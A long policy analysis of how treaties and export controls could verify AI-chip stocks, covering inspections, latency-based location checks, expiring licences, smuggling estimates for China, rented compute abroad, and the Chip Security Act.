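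Inspectors may be shown substitutes instead of the real chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly displayed dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers at an inspection, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The two researchers advise inspectors to check that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it confirm its identity cryptographically.

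A regulator can also have chips sent in for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. Avellar and Grunewald propose drawing serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip that arrives on time was almost certainly in the country when the request went out, so an export regulator could check whether a buyer in Malaysia had moved its chips across a border. The method would be much less useful for locating chips within a treaty party's own territory, because an official could take a chip from a secret site in Sichuan, deliver it in Beijing within two days and put it back the following week.

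To verify a treaty, inspectors would need to find the chip in its declared building, preferably on an unannounced visit. Scher and Thiergart propose adding cameras that continuously watch the chips and the exits, and moving AI chips into fewer sites so that there is less to watch. Video inspection without visits is cheaper but weaker, because a host might now replace the live feed with AI-generated video. To counter this, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the inspector make unpredictable requests during the video session, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

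In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Afterwards it began to assess everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities. A chip registry would help with that kind of assessment because inspectors would know how many chips they had to account for, but they could still miss unregistered chips.

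Sworn statements are the least expensive way to track chips. A company officer declares under oath where the chips are, and a court can punish the officer for lying. This works best where the officer fears the court more than the government. In a closed state, a manager whose superiors ordered a false statement would be in more danger from telling the truth than from lying. Declarations therefore do little to offset closed states' ability to hide AI projects unless there is another way to check them.

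### Timing a signed reply

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to check a chip's location over the internet, without a visit. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is in effect an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code unique to that chip, and sends back the result. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. With times from several landmarks, the server can estimate the chip's position by triangulation.

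The timing gives a limit on distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a server's signal within 10 ms, it is within about 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. Sanya, at the southern end of the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal through fibre would need at least 20 ms to get there and back. A reply within 10 ms therefore rules out Sanya and everywhere in China farther north.

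Only a fast reply helps to locate a chip. Detours, congestion and the time the chip takes to sign all delay the reply, so one that arrives after 40 ms is consistent with any distance from zero to 4,000 km. An owner can make a chip look farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private cables can still make a chip seem closer. This works if the verifier bases the distance limit on the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which takes indirect routes. Using the maximum physical speed avoids the problem but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. A 10 ms reply by radio, which travels at almost 300 km per ms, could come from 1,500 km away, which is still well short of Sanya.

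Satellite navigation is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The timing method is cheap: Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version of the method on Nvidia's H100. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips in its data centres.

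The method establishes a chip's identity and rough position, often precisely enough to identify the country. It does not reveal what the chip is computing, and it does not work while the chip is in a crate or warehouse, or disconnected. A chip that does not respond could be broken, in storage or running in a secret data centre.

Rough location is also less useful for verifying a treaty than for enforcing export controls. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Beijing covers about 3 million square kilometres, and a registered chip could move from a declared site to a hidden one without leaving it. To place a chip within 10 km, the whole exchange between the landmark and the chip would have to take no more than 0.1 ms, and each extra 0.1 ms the chip spent signing would add another 10 km to the uncertainty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that precision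 can be very high when the landmark is very close. The verifying side would then need a secure server in or beside each declared data centre, since anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. A closed state would have to agree to these servers, as it would to inspections.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests another test that might suit a treaty better. The verifier sets a computing task that a large group of chips can finish in time only if they are all in one place. A data centre that passes has probably not lent half its chips to smaller sites, at least at the time of the test. The survey, published in 2024, lists locating chips accurately as an unsolved problem.

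### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep running. It lasts for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computation, and the owner must renew it before it runs out, or the chip stops or slows down. An owner who keeps a chip offline to hide it therefore soon loses the use of it, so the supplier doesn't have to work out why a chip has stopped responding. Scher and Thiergart say an international regulator could issue the licences, and point out that governments might then not need to know where a chip is.

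The length of the licence limits how much computing a cheat can do with hidden chips. If licences last 30 days and 10,000 H100s disappear just after renewal, they can finish a run of 10²⁵ operations before the licences expire. With one-week licences, they would complete less than a quarter of it. But with shorter licences, a fault in the licensing system would stop honest users' computers sooner.

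A valid licence shows that the issuer has allowed a chip to run, but not that the chip is doing permitted work, unless the issuer demands other evidence before each renewal, such as an inspection or a record of past computations. Licensing also lets the issuer switch off another country's computers, so a state would care a great deal about who issued the licences.

No government requires such licences for AI chips yet. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

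### Keeping the key secret

Every remote check depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts the key, another device near the landmark can sign replies as if it were the chip, while the chip itself runs somewhere else. Licences also depend on nobody being able to remove the mechanism that enforces them. A state that has bought the chips can study them in a laboratory for as long as it likes, which is much harder to defend against than an attack over the internet.

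Scher and Thiergart judge existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states. They found no sign that the protection of the H100's private key had undergone extremely rigorous testing. In its 2026 summary of their work, MIRI states that chipmakers did not design the security of current chips to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop.

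Supporters of location checks reply that imperfect checks can still be worthwhile. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Each chip has its own key, so the work does grow with the number of chips. The argument is good against smugglers, who need a profit, but weaker against a government. Scher and Thiergart assume an adversary that spends billions of dollars on its AI project and perhaps billions more on evading verification. How far the argument holds depends on what it costs to extract each further key once a laboratory knows how.

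Better tamper resistance would make tracking harder to disable. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tries to open it. The secure processor can be slow and simple, which makes it easier to protect than the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop the devices and another year to produce them and fit them to existing chips. The installer needs the chips for a while, so the method cannot be used on chips that a state has already hidden. Ordinary tamper-evident seals are simpler, but they only record an intrusion for an inspector to find later.

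Until such hardware exists, Scher and Thiergart would rely on physical inspections, which governments could begin almost immediately if the host country let inspectors in. For now, therefore, suppliers' remote checks do not remove the need for access to a closed state's territory.

### What Nvidia and Congress had done by December 2026

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software for monitoring chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. The company did not say whether the software would work against smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by 30 November 2026. If all of those are frontier AI chips, they are about one in 200 of the world's 20.2 million.

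On that day Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for certain "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, these companies will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

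Congress may soon require more. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

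The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money. By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final text, according to people who described private negotiations to Eastland. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

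The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main industry body, opposed the Act. In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), it called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that a hasty mandate could damage trust in American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that compulsory location features could give attackers new ways into the systems that use them. But Foster, who co-sponsors the House bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

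Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is strong evidence that tracking chips is feasible. The system is still untested, though, and it would have to cover millions of chips whose owners may want to deceive it.

The Act allows different methods. Infobae lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals that a chip sends when it connects. The same MIT Technology Review article reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals were the cheapest of these. The article also calls them the hardest to evade. This is a strong case for using signals in export enforcement, where the bureau has few inspectors and the opponent is usually a trading company. But an inspector's visit could be worth the extra cost against a state that might extract keys.

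### Export enforcement and treaties

Avellar and Grunewald hope that export controls will test methods that a treaty could use later. They estimate that timed location checks could be ready within about a year, whereas Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years for secure chips. The estimates are compatible because Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart want chips that can withstand a major power.

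Even with stronger security, Fleet Intelligence would not work as a treaty tool, because it gives one government evidence about overseas customers through software written by a company under that government's law. The Chip Security Act likewise covers only chips that leave the United States. China could not use either to check American compliance, and the United States probably wouldn't accept a Huawei program as proof of Chinese compliance. Both parties to a treaty would need the same information about each other's chips, either directly or from a body they both trusted.

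They would also have to trust the hardware. Chinese officials have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, which the company denies. Scher and Thiergart think both sides have reason to worry, since any firm in the supply chain could plant a weakness that lets its own government extract keys. They suggest that the parties examine chip designs and test finished chips together, though doing this for all of a data centre's equipment might take years. A separate secure processor might be easier to agree on. Open designs for simple processors already exist, and one that only signs replies and checks licences would not need to be as fast as an AI chip.

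## How many chips escape the suppliers' count

A secure processor can vouch only for the chip it is fitted to, and a registry covers only the chips that somebody has entered. A government planning a secret project would use other chips. To work out how many it might have, an inspector can draw up a balance for the country:

most chips it could be hiding = chips held before tracking began + diverted imports + undeclared home production − declared chips − worn-out chips

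Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance for plutonium and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The difference is an upper limit on how much a country could be hiding, so a country with a large difference may still be hiding nothing.

The chips held before tracking began include all those the country bought legally while nobody kept a register. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024 alone, mostly H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within American export limits. An H20 performs only about 15% as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100, so a plain count of chips can greatly overstate computing power. Diverted imports are chips that the sellers' records place with another buyer or in another country. This section sets undeclared home production at zero to isolate what suppliers could know.

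A dishonest government could exaggerate either subtraction. If it declares 10,000 chips that don't exist, the ceiling falls by 10,000 but its hidden stock stays the same. False reports of scrapping have the same effect. Inspectors should therefore subtract only what they have checked. At the American supercomputing centre's rate, a country with 1.8 million chips would lose only about 8,000 a year to genuine wear.

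Nvidia's records allow a balance like this for one customer, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to some 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's count does not show where they are. They could be in China, in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported that Malaysia's trade ministry, which has jurisdiction over Megaspeed's local subsidiary, denied in November 2026 that it had cleared either firm.

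### Traced and untraced chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million to named companies. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures are almost certainly amounts of computing power, not numbers of chips as Koopmanschap and Barten describe them, because Epoch AI elsewhere estimates total sales up to the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

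"Traced" also has a weaker meaning here than it would in a registry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that its researchers mostly start with the chip companies' revenue and divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. They did not follow serial numbers, and the results describe who owns the computing power without establishing where it is or who uses it. This limitation matters little for most of the world's stock, because five American companies hold an estimated 71% of it, according to Epoch AI, and they are unlikely to be hiding chips for the Chinese government.

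Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the bound is too low for a state that can requisition chips from its own companies. The 1.12 million attributed to China have Chinese owners, and the government could take some of them for a secret project. An inspector would have to treat them as unaccounted for until someone had checked that they were in a declared building.

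The delay between sale and operation creates another gap. Epoch AI estimates that if this delay is three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, compared with the 20 million sold. The 4 million or so still between factory and data centre were nearly as many as the untraced chips. An opening inventory would have to include warehouses and shipments, because a country could otherwise keep chips out of the count by leaving them in storage until the inspectors had finished.

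These totals are also going out of date quickly. The owner data end in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's (2026) comparison of Huawei and Nvidia projects that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all companies had sold by the end of 2025. Unless tracing has improved greatly, the untraced amount has probably grown too.

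### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. In April 2026 its researchers estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

One estimate starts at the export end of the trade, where publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Correcting for false allegations and undetected cases gives a median of 530,000. A second estimate, from the Chinese end, multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the amount each might sell, which gives 700,000.

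The correction for undetected cases is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI assumes that the public record covers between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases also make up most of the list, with Super Micro accounting for 141,000 of the 282,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000. The Super Micro indictment alleges $2.5 billion in diverted sales but explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that most of the $2.5 billion worth did.

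Earlier estimates are similar, but they provide less confirmation than independent estimates would. In a 2025 working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used their figure to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used parts of their model for the Chinese side of its own estimate. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the number or size of the sellers, both later estimates contain some of the same error.

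Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may not have contained AI chips, and customs statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Still, a gap this large on a single route makes the lower end of Epoch AI's range easy to believe.

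Documented shipments come to much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It counted only chips named in the records it had, and considers its totals almost certainly too low. One case that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s that prosecutors believe reached China. Those chips alone could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations in less than a month.

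### The balance filled in

Nobody has declared or verified any Chinese chips under a treaty, and wear is small enough to ignore, so the balance for the end of 2025 contains only additions.

| China, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made openly at home | 1.12 million | 1.12 million | 1.12 million |
| Diverted imports | 0.29 million | 0.66 million | 1.6 million |
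| Undeclared home production | set to zero | set to zero | set to zero |
| Ceiling before any declaration | 1.41 million | 1.78 million | 2.72 million |
| Ceiling if inspectors verify all 1.12 million | 0.29 million | 0.66 million | 1.6 million |

The top row includes Huawei's Ascend chips because Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of them to Chinese customers. The row's figure is also an estimate, although the table gives no range for it. If the figure were 10% too high, 112,000 chips would appear to be missing from even an honest declaration.

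Epoch AI's newer database of chip imports is based on customs records and domestic production instead of ownership. By its estimate, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China. Ten percent of the 20.2 million would be about 2 million, which is reasonably close to the table's 1.78 million, though the newer data may extend further into 2026.

How serious the remainder is depends on the cap. The following figures use the central estimates.

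| Breach | H100s needed | Smuggled stock as a multiple of this | Share of China's 1.78 million that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations in a month | 1,000 | 660 | 0.06% |
| 10²⁵ operations in a month | 10,000 | 66 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁷ operations in a year | 80,000 | 8 | 4.5% |
| 10²⁷ operations in a month | 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 56% |

To rule out a breach of either of the two stricter caps, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of China's chips. The uncertainty about smuggling alone currently spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low estimate, would be enough to breach the loosest cap in about three and a half months.

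Beijing does not necessarily have these 660,000 chips ready for a secret project. Smuggled chips went to many buyers, most of whom presumably wanted them for ordinary business. The government would have to find the chips, take them over and connect chips of different models, and some owners would notice. But selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so owners have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington.

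### Dies and memory

Chips can also enter a country in parts. In 2024 Huawei obtained about three million logic dies from TSMC through an intermediary, even though American rules barred TSMC from supplying it without a licence. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes the figure to SemiAnalysis and the researcher Lennart Heim. Estimates usually put the wafers' value at about $500 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so three million are enough for roughly 1.5 million chips.

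Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei stockpiled these before the United States restricted HBM exports on 2 December 2024 (Mondaq, *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*). Estimates of the stockpile range from 11.7 million to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.5 to 1.6 million chips. Samsung shipped seven million stacks in one month before the controls. These purchases were legal, so the memory counts as stock held before tracking began, while the dies count as diverted imports.

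Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's production imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. The dies could therefore yield around 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than 100 times the quantity needed to break a cap of 10²⁵ operations in a month. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case contained 141,000 H100-equivalents. Per dollar, the dies offered more than 40 times as much potential computing power as the servers, although Huawei still had to pay for memory and assembly. An official who monitored trade by value could easily have overlooked the dies.

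Huawei had already turned much of this material into finished chips by the end of 2025, and the table's top row includes those. But Epoch AI estimates that the remaining stockpile, together with HBM smuggled in during 2025, could be enough to make another 430,000 910C chips in 2026. These would equal about 340,000 H100s, or about half the central estimate of smuggled chips. An inventory of finished chips at the end of 2025 would have missed them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026, after which inspectors could look for the finished chips.

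A registry that begins with finished chips could therefore be far off. TSMC knew how many wafers it had sold and Samsung knew how many memory stacks it had sold, so the suppliers could have included both in the count. But TSMC was wrong about who its customer was, and someone would have had to compare the two companies' records to count the parts.

### 678,000 chips or almost none

Figures for 2026 conflict even on the legal trade. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Reuters report of data from the market-research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of the year, 44% fewer than a year earlier but still 34% of the market. But a different Reuters report, published by The Standard in December, cites Nvidia's August statement that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero.

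Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even at $10,000 each, 678,000 chips would bring in almost $7 billion. Licensed sales don't explain it either. The United States considers exports of the H20 and the faster H200 case by case, and in 2026 China made exceptions to its own restrictions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But licensed sales should appear in both Nvidia's revenue and IDC's count.

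The figures may count different events. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so a chip that Nvidia sold in 2025 could reach a Chinese buyer in 2026. The August statement may also cover different months from IDC's count, and IDC may include cheaper cards that Nvidia does not class as data-centre products.

IDC might also be counting smuggled chips, but smuggling would have had to rise nearly fivefold to explain the whole difference. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or 140,000 in half a year. A combination of delayed deliveries, lower-end cards and some smuggling seems more likely, but the published figures do not show the proportions.

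The balance depends heavily on the type of chip. If all 678,000 were H20s, they would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all H200s, which match the H100's peak speed, they would add 678,000. An inspector could not safely enter either number, or zero, without shipment records showing each chip's model and destination.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China, by renting time on them in a foreign data centre. These chips do not belong in the balance, because they are outside the country and their supplier may know exactly where they are, but it is uncertain who the customer is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts the chips China can rent as well as those inside its borders.

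Estimates of how much compute China rents from the cloud vary extremely widely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are commercially available to rent worldwide. China could be using anywhere from 670,000 to all of them. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half ran only AI chips, at about one megawatt per thousand H100-equivalents, it would hold about 700,000 H100-equivalents, though some of it presumably runs ordinary servers.

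Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia collects some customer information from its cloud partners and limits Chinese business to 49% of their services. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia in late November 2026 to share its customer records. Malaysia's government, which has the authority to inspect the data centres, thus lacked customer information that Nvidia had.

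A 2023 American rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but for years it was unclear whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Many companies concluded that it did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that renting was illegal all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

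The bureau released an explicit rule on 16 November 2026, to take effect on publication three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and the other restricted countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. One unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than a year to perform 10²⁵.

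National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and must resolve the matter before shipping if the centre will not provide enough information. A seller therefore cannot comply simply by not asking who the customers are. The threshold applies to single data centres and to linked ones taken together. A data centre that later starts renting to Chinese companies on this scale also needs authorisation, even if its chips arrived long before, and operators already doing so have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence.

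According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion. It exempts chips going to American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements.

Renting chips should be easier to police than smuggling them, because the data centre is outside the closed state, its operator can be questioned in court, and a supplier state can have access cut off within hours of discovering a breach. But a customer can conceal who ultimately owns it. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, and to confirm that a customer qualifies, the operator would have to know what the chips were computing.

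### Weak enforcement or a limit of the method

Supporters of supplier-based verification can fairly reply that these numbers come from a period when nobody tracked chips, so they are weak evidence of what tracking could do. Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for some foreign cloud companies only on 30 November 2026. Governments also cooperated poorly. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. C4ADS likewise thinks the gap can be closed if governments coordinate and someone verifies who has the chips after sale.

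A server rack found in Shanghai supports both sides. It held 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that had assembled the rack, traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025. Gigabyte had obtained the export permits and a promise not to resell the equipment. Its records identified the buyer once the rack was found, but for about a year they had not shown that the rack was in the wrong country. Quartz reports that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that such servers were easy to track because they weighed nearly two tons, and that a Commerce Department official contradicted this. A periodic location check might well have shown that this rack had been moved to China.

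Enforcement can also catch shipments in transit. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips in October 2026 and 72 in June, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, a common design, the two seizures stopped about 800 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled. An 83% cut, to 80,000 a year, seems achievable with compulsory tracking. Getting below 10,000 would take a 98% cut while supply grows. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100-equivalents in a year, losing one in 2,300 amounts to 10,000.

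A treaty could also reduce the demand for smuggling. Export controls try to deny China the best chips, so ordinary companies there have a commercial reason to buy them illegally. A treaty that allowed China to import and declare chips would remove much of that reason. Some of the remaining smugglers would work for the government and have more money and patience than a trading company, but customs officers would have fewer illegal shipments to look for.

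The reply about enforcement is persuasive for future shipments, but much less so for the chips already in China. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if an agreement can track all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. But that opening inventory is the most uncertain part of the count, and better enforcement afterwards cannot make it more certain. Chips wear out slowly, and better algorithms would make the hidden ones more useful each year.

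Delaying an agreement makes its opening inventory harder. By Epoch AI's central estimates, smugglers brought three times as much computing power into China in 2025 as in 2024. The parties could give Chinese companies less reason to conceal smuggled chips by promising not to penalise anyone for them. But inspectors would still be comparing the declared total with an estimate whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

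## Whether supplier states can carry the burden of proof

Suppliers' records cannot establish how many chips China held before tracking began, but they could change who has to account for later deliveries. Supplier-based verification moves only part of the burden of proof from the closed state to its suppliers. The suppliers take on much of the work of producing evidence, but the closed state still bears most of the burden of admitting inspectors. How much of the expense moves to the suppliers is uncertain.

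### Evidence, access and cost

Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. The Prover will find it hard to show that something does not exist. China could open every declared data centre to foreigners, and the United States might still suspect that there were undeclared ones. Suppliers' records let the Verifier ask about specific chips. If Nvidia has delivered 100,000 chips to Chinese buyers and China declares 60,000, the Verifier can ask about the other 40,000 by serial number.

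Suppliers can therefore show how many chips entered the country through legal sales, but the buying state still has to say where they are now, and it might refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that other states could assume that a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. China would then have to find the missing 40,000 chips or explain what happened to them.

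For smuggled chips, though, the records give the wrong country. Gigabyte's records placed the server rack found in Shanghai with a customer in Malaysia, so Malaysia would have had to explain why the rack was missing. A government could therefore be presumed guilty when it had neither hidden the chips nor known that they had left the country.

Who can produce the evidence also depends on what it is about. Avellar and Grunewald separate checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for, and consider the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters and accredited outside auditors as candidates to do the checking. An exporter knows the first delivery address better than anyone. A data centre's operator is better placed to identify the customers, and perhaps only the customers know what the chips compute.

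The burden of admitting inspectors stays mostly with the closed state, which must consent to random checks of chips, landmark servers close enough to locate them, and searches of suspected sites. But supplier states would have to admit inspectors too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors monitor fabs with cameras, interview employees and audit inventories to confirm that each plant makes and ships only what it reports. The most important plants are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Sending Chinese officials to inspect TSMC would be a diplomatic problem, so an international team would probably have to carry out the inspections.

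Tracking chips is cheap for the companies that would pay for it. The Standard reports that the Chip Security Act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, but the highest estimate for a network of landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts Nvidia's revenue at $115.8 billion for one quarter, or about $12.5 million every 14 minutes. Inspections inside China would be a separate expense that the parties would have to divide.

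| Burden | What suppliers and their governments take on | What stays with the buying state |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Numbers, models and first destinations of chips sold | Where the chips are now and what they compute |
| Admitting inspectors | Access to fabs, packaging plants and sales records | Access to data centres and suspected sites |
| Paying | Record-keeping, tracking software and landmark servers | Staff time and disruption during visits, and perhaps a share of the inspectors' costs |

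Refusing to sell costs companies far more than tracking does, but it is a different use of a supplier's position.

### Refusing to sell and observing the buyer

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes two powers of a state with legal authority over the hub of an international network. The state can shut others out (the chokepoint effect) or gather information from whatever passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to follow terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions.

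Refusing access, or threatening to, can weaken a supplier's ability to monitor users. Russia began to build its own messaging network in 2014, after Western politicians proposed cutting it off from SWIFT. Messages sent through the Russian network leave no record with SWIFT in Belgium. Chip suppliers have the same problem, because a buyer they refuse, or one who expects to be refused, has a reason to get chips from someone who keeps no records for those suppliers.

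A simple relation shows what is at stake:

unobserved computing power = total computing power × (1 − share observed).

Suppose, for illustration, that China would have 3 million H100-equivalents if suppliers sold freely and 1 million if they refused to sell. Suppose also that outsiders could track 95% of the larger stock but only 40% of the smaller one, because more of it would be smuggled or made at home. Refusal would then cut China's total by two thirds but quadruple the unobserved part, which could support a secret project, from 150,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents.

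The comparison depends on how well tracking works. If suppliers could track only 75% of the larger stock, free sales would leave 750,000 chips unobserved, and refusing to sell would be the safer policy even for verification. In this example, the two policies break even at 80%. Nobody has shown that a supplier can track that large a share of chips in a country whose government does not want them tracked.

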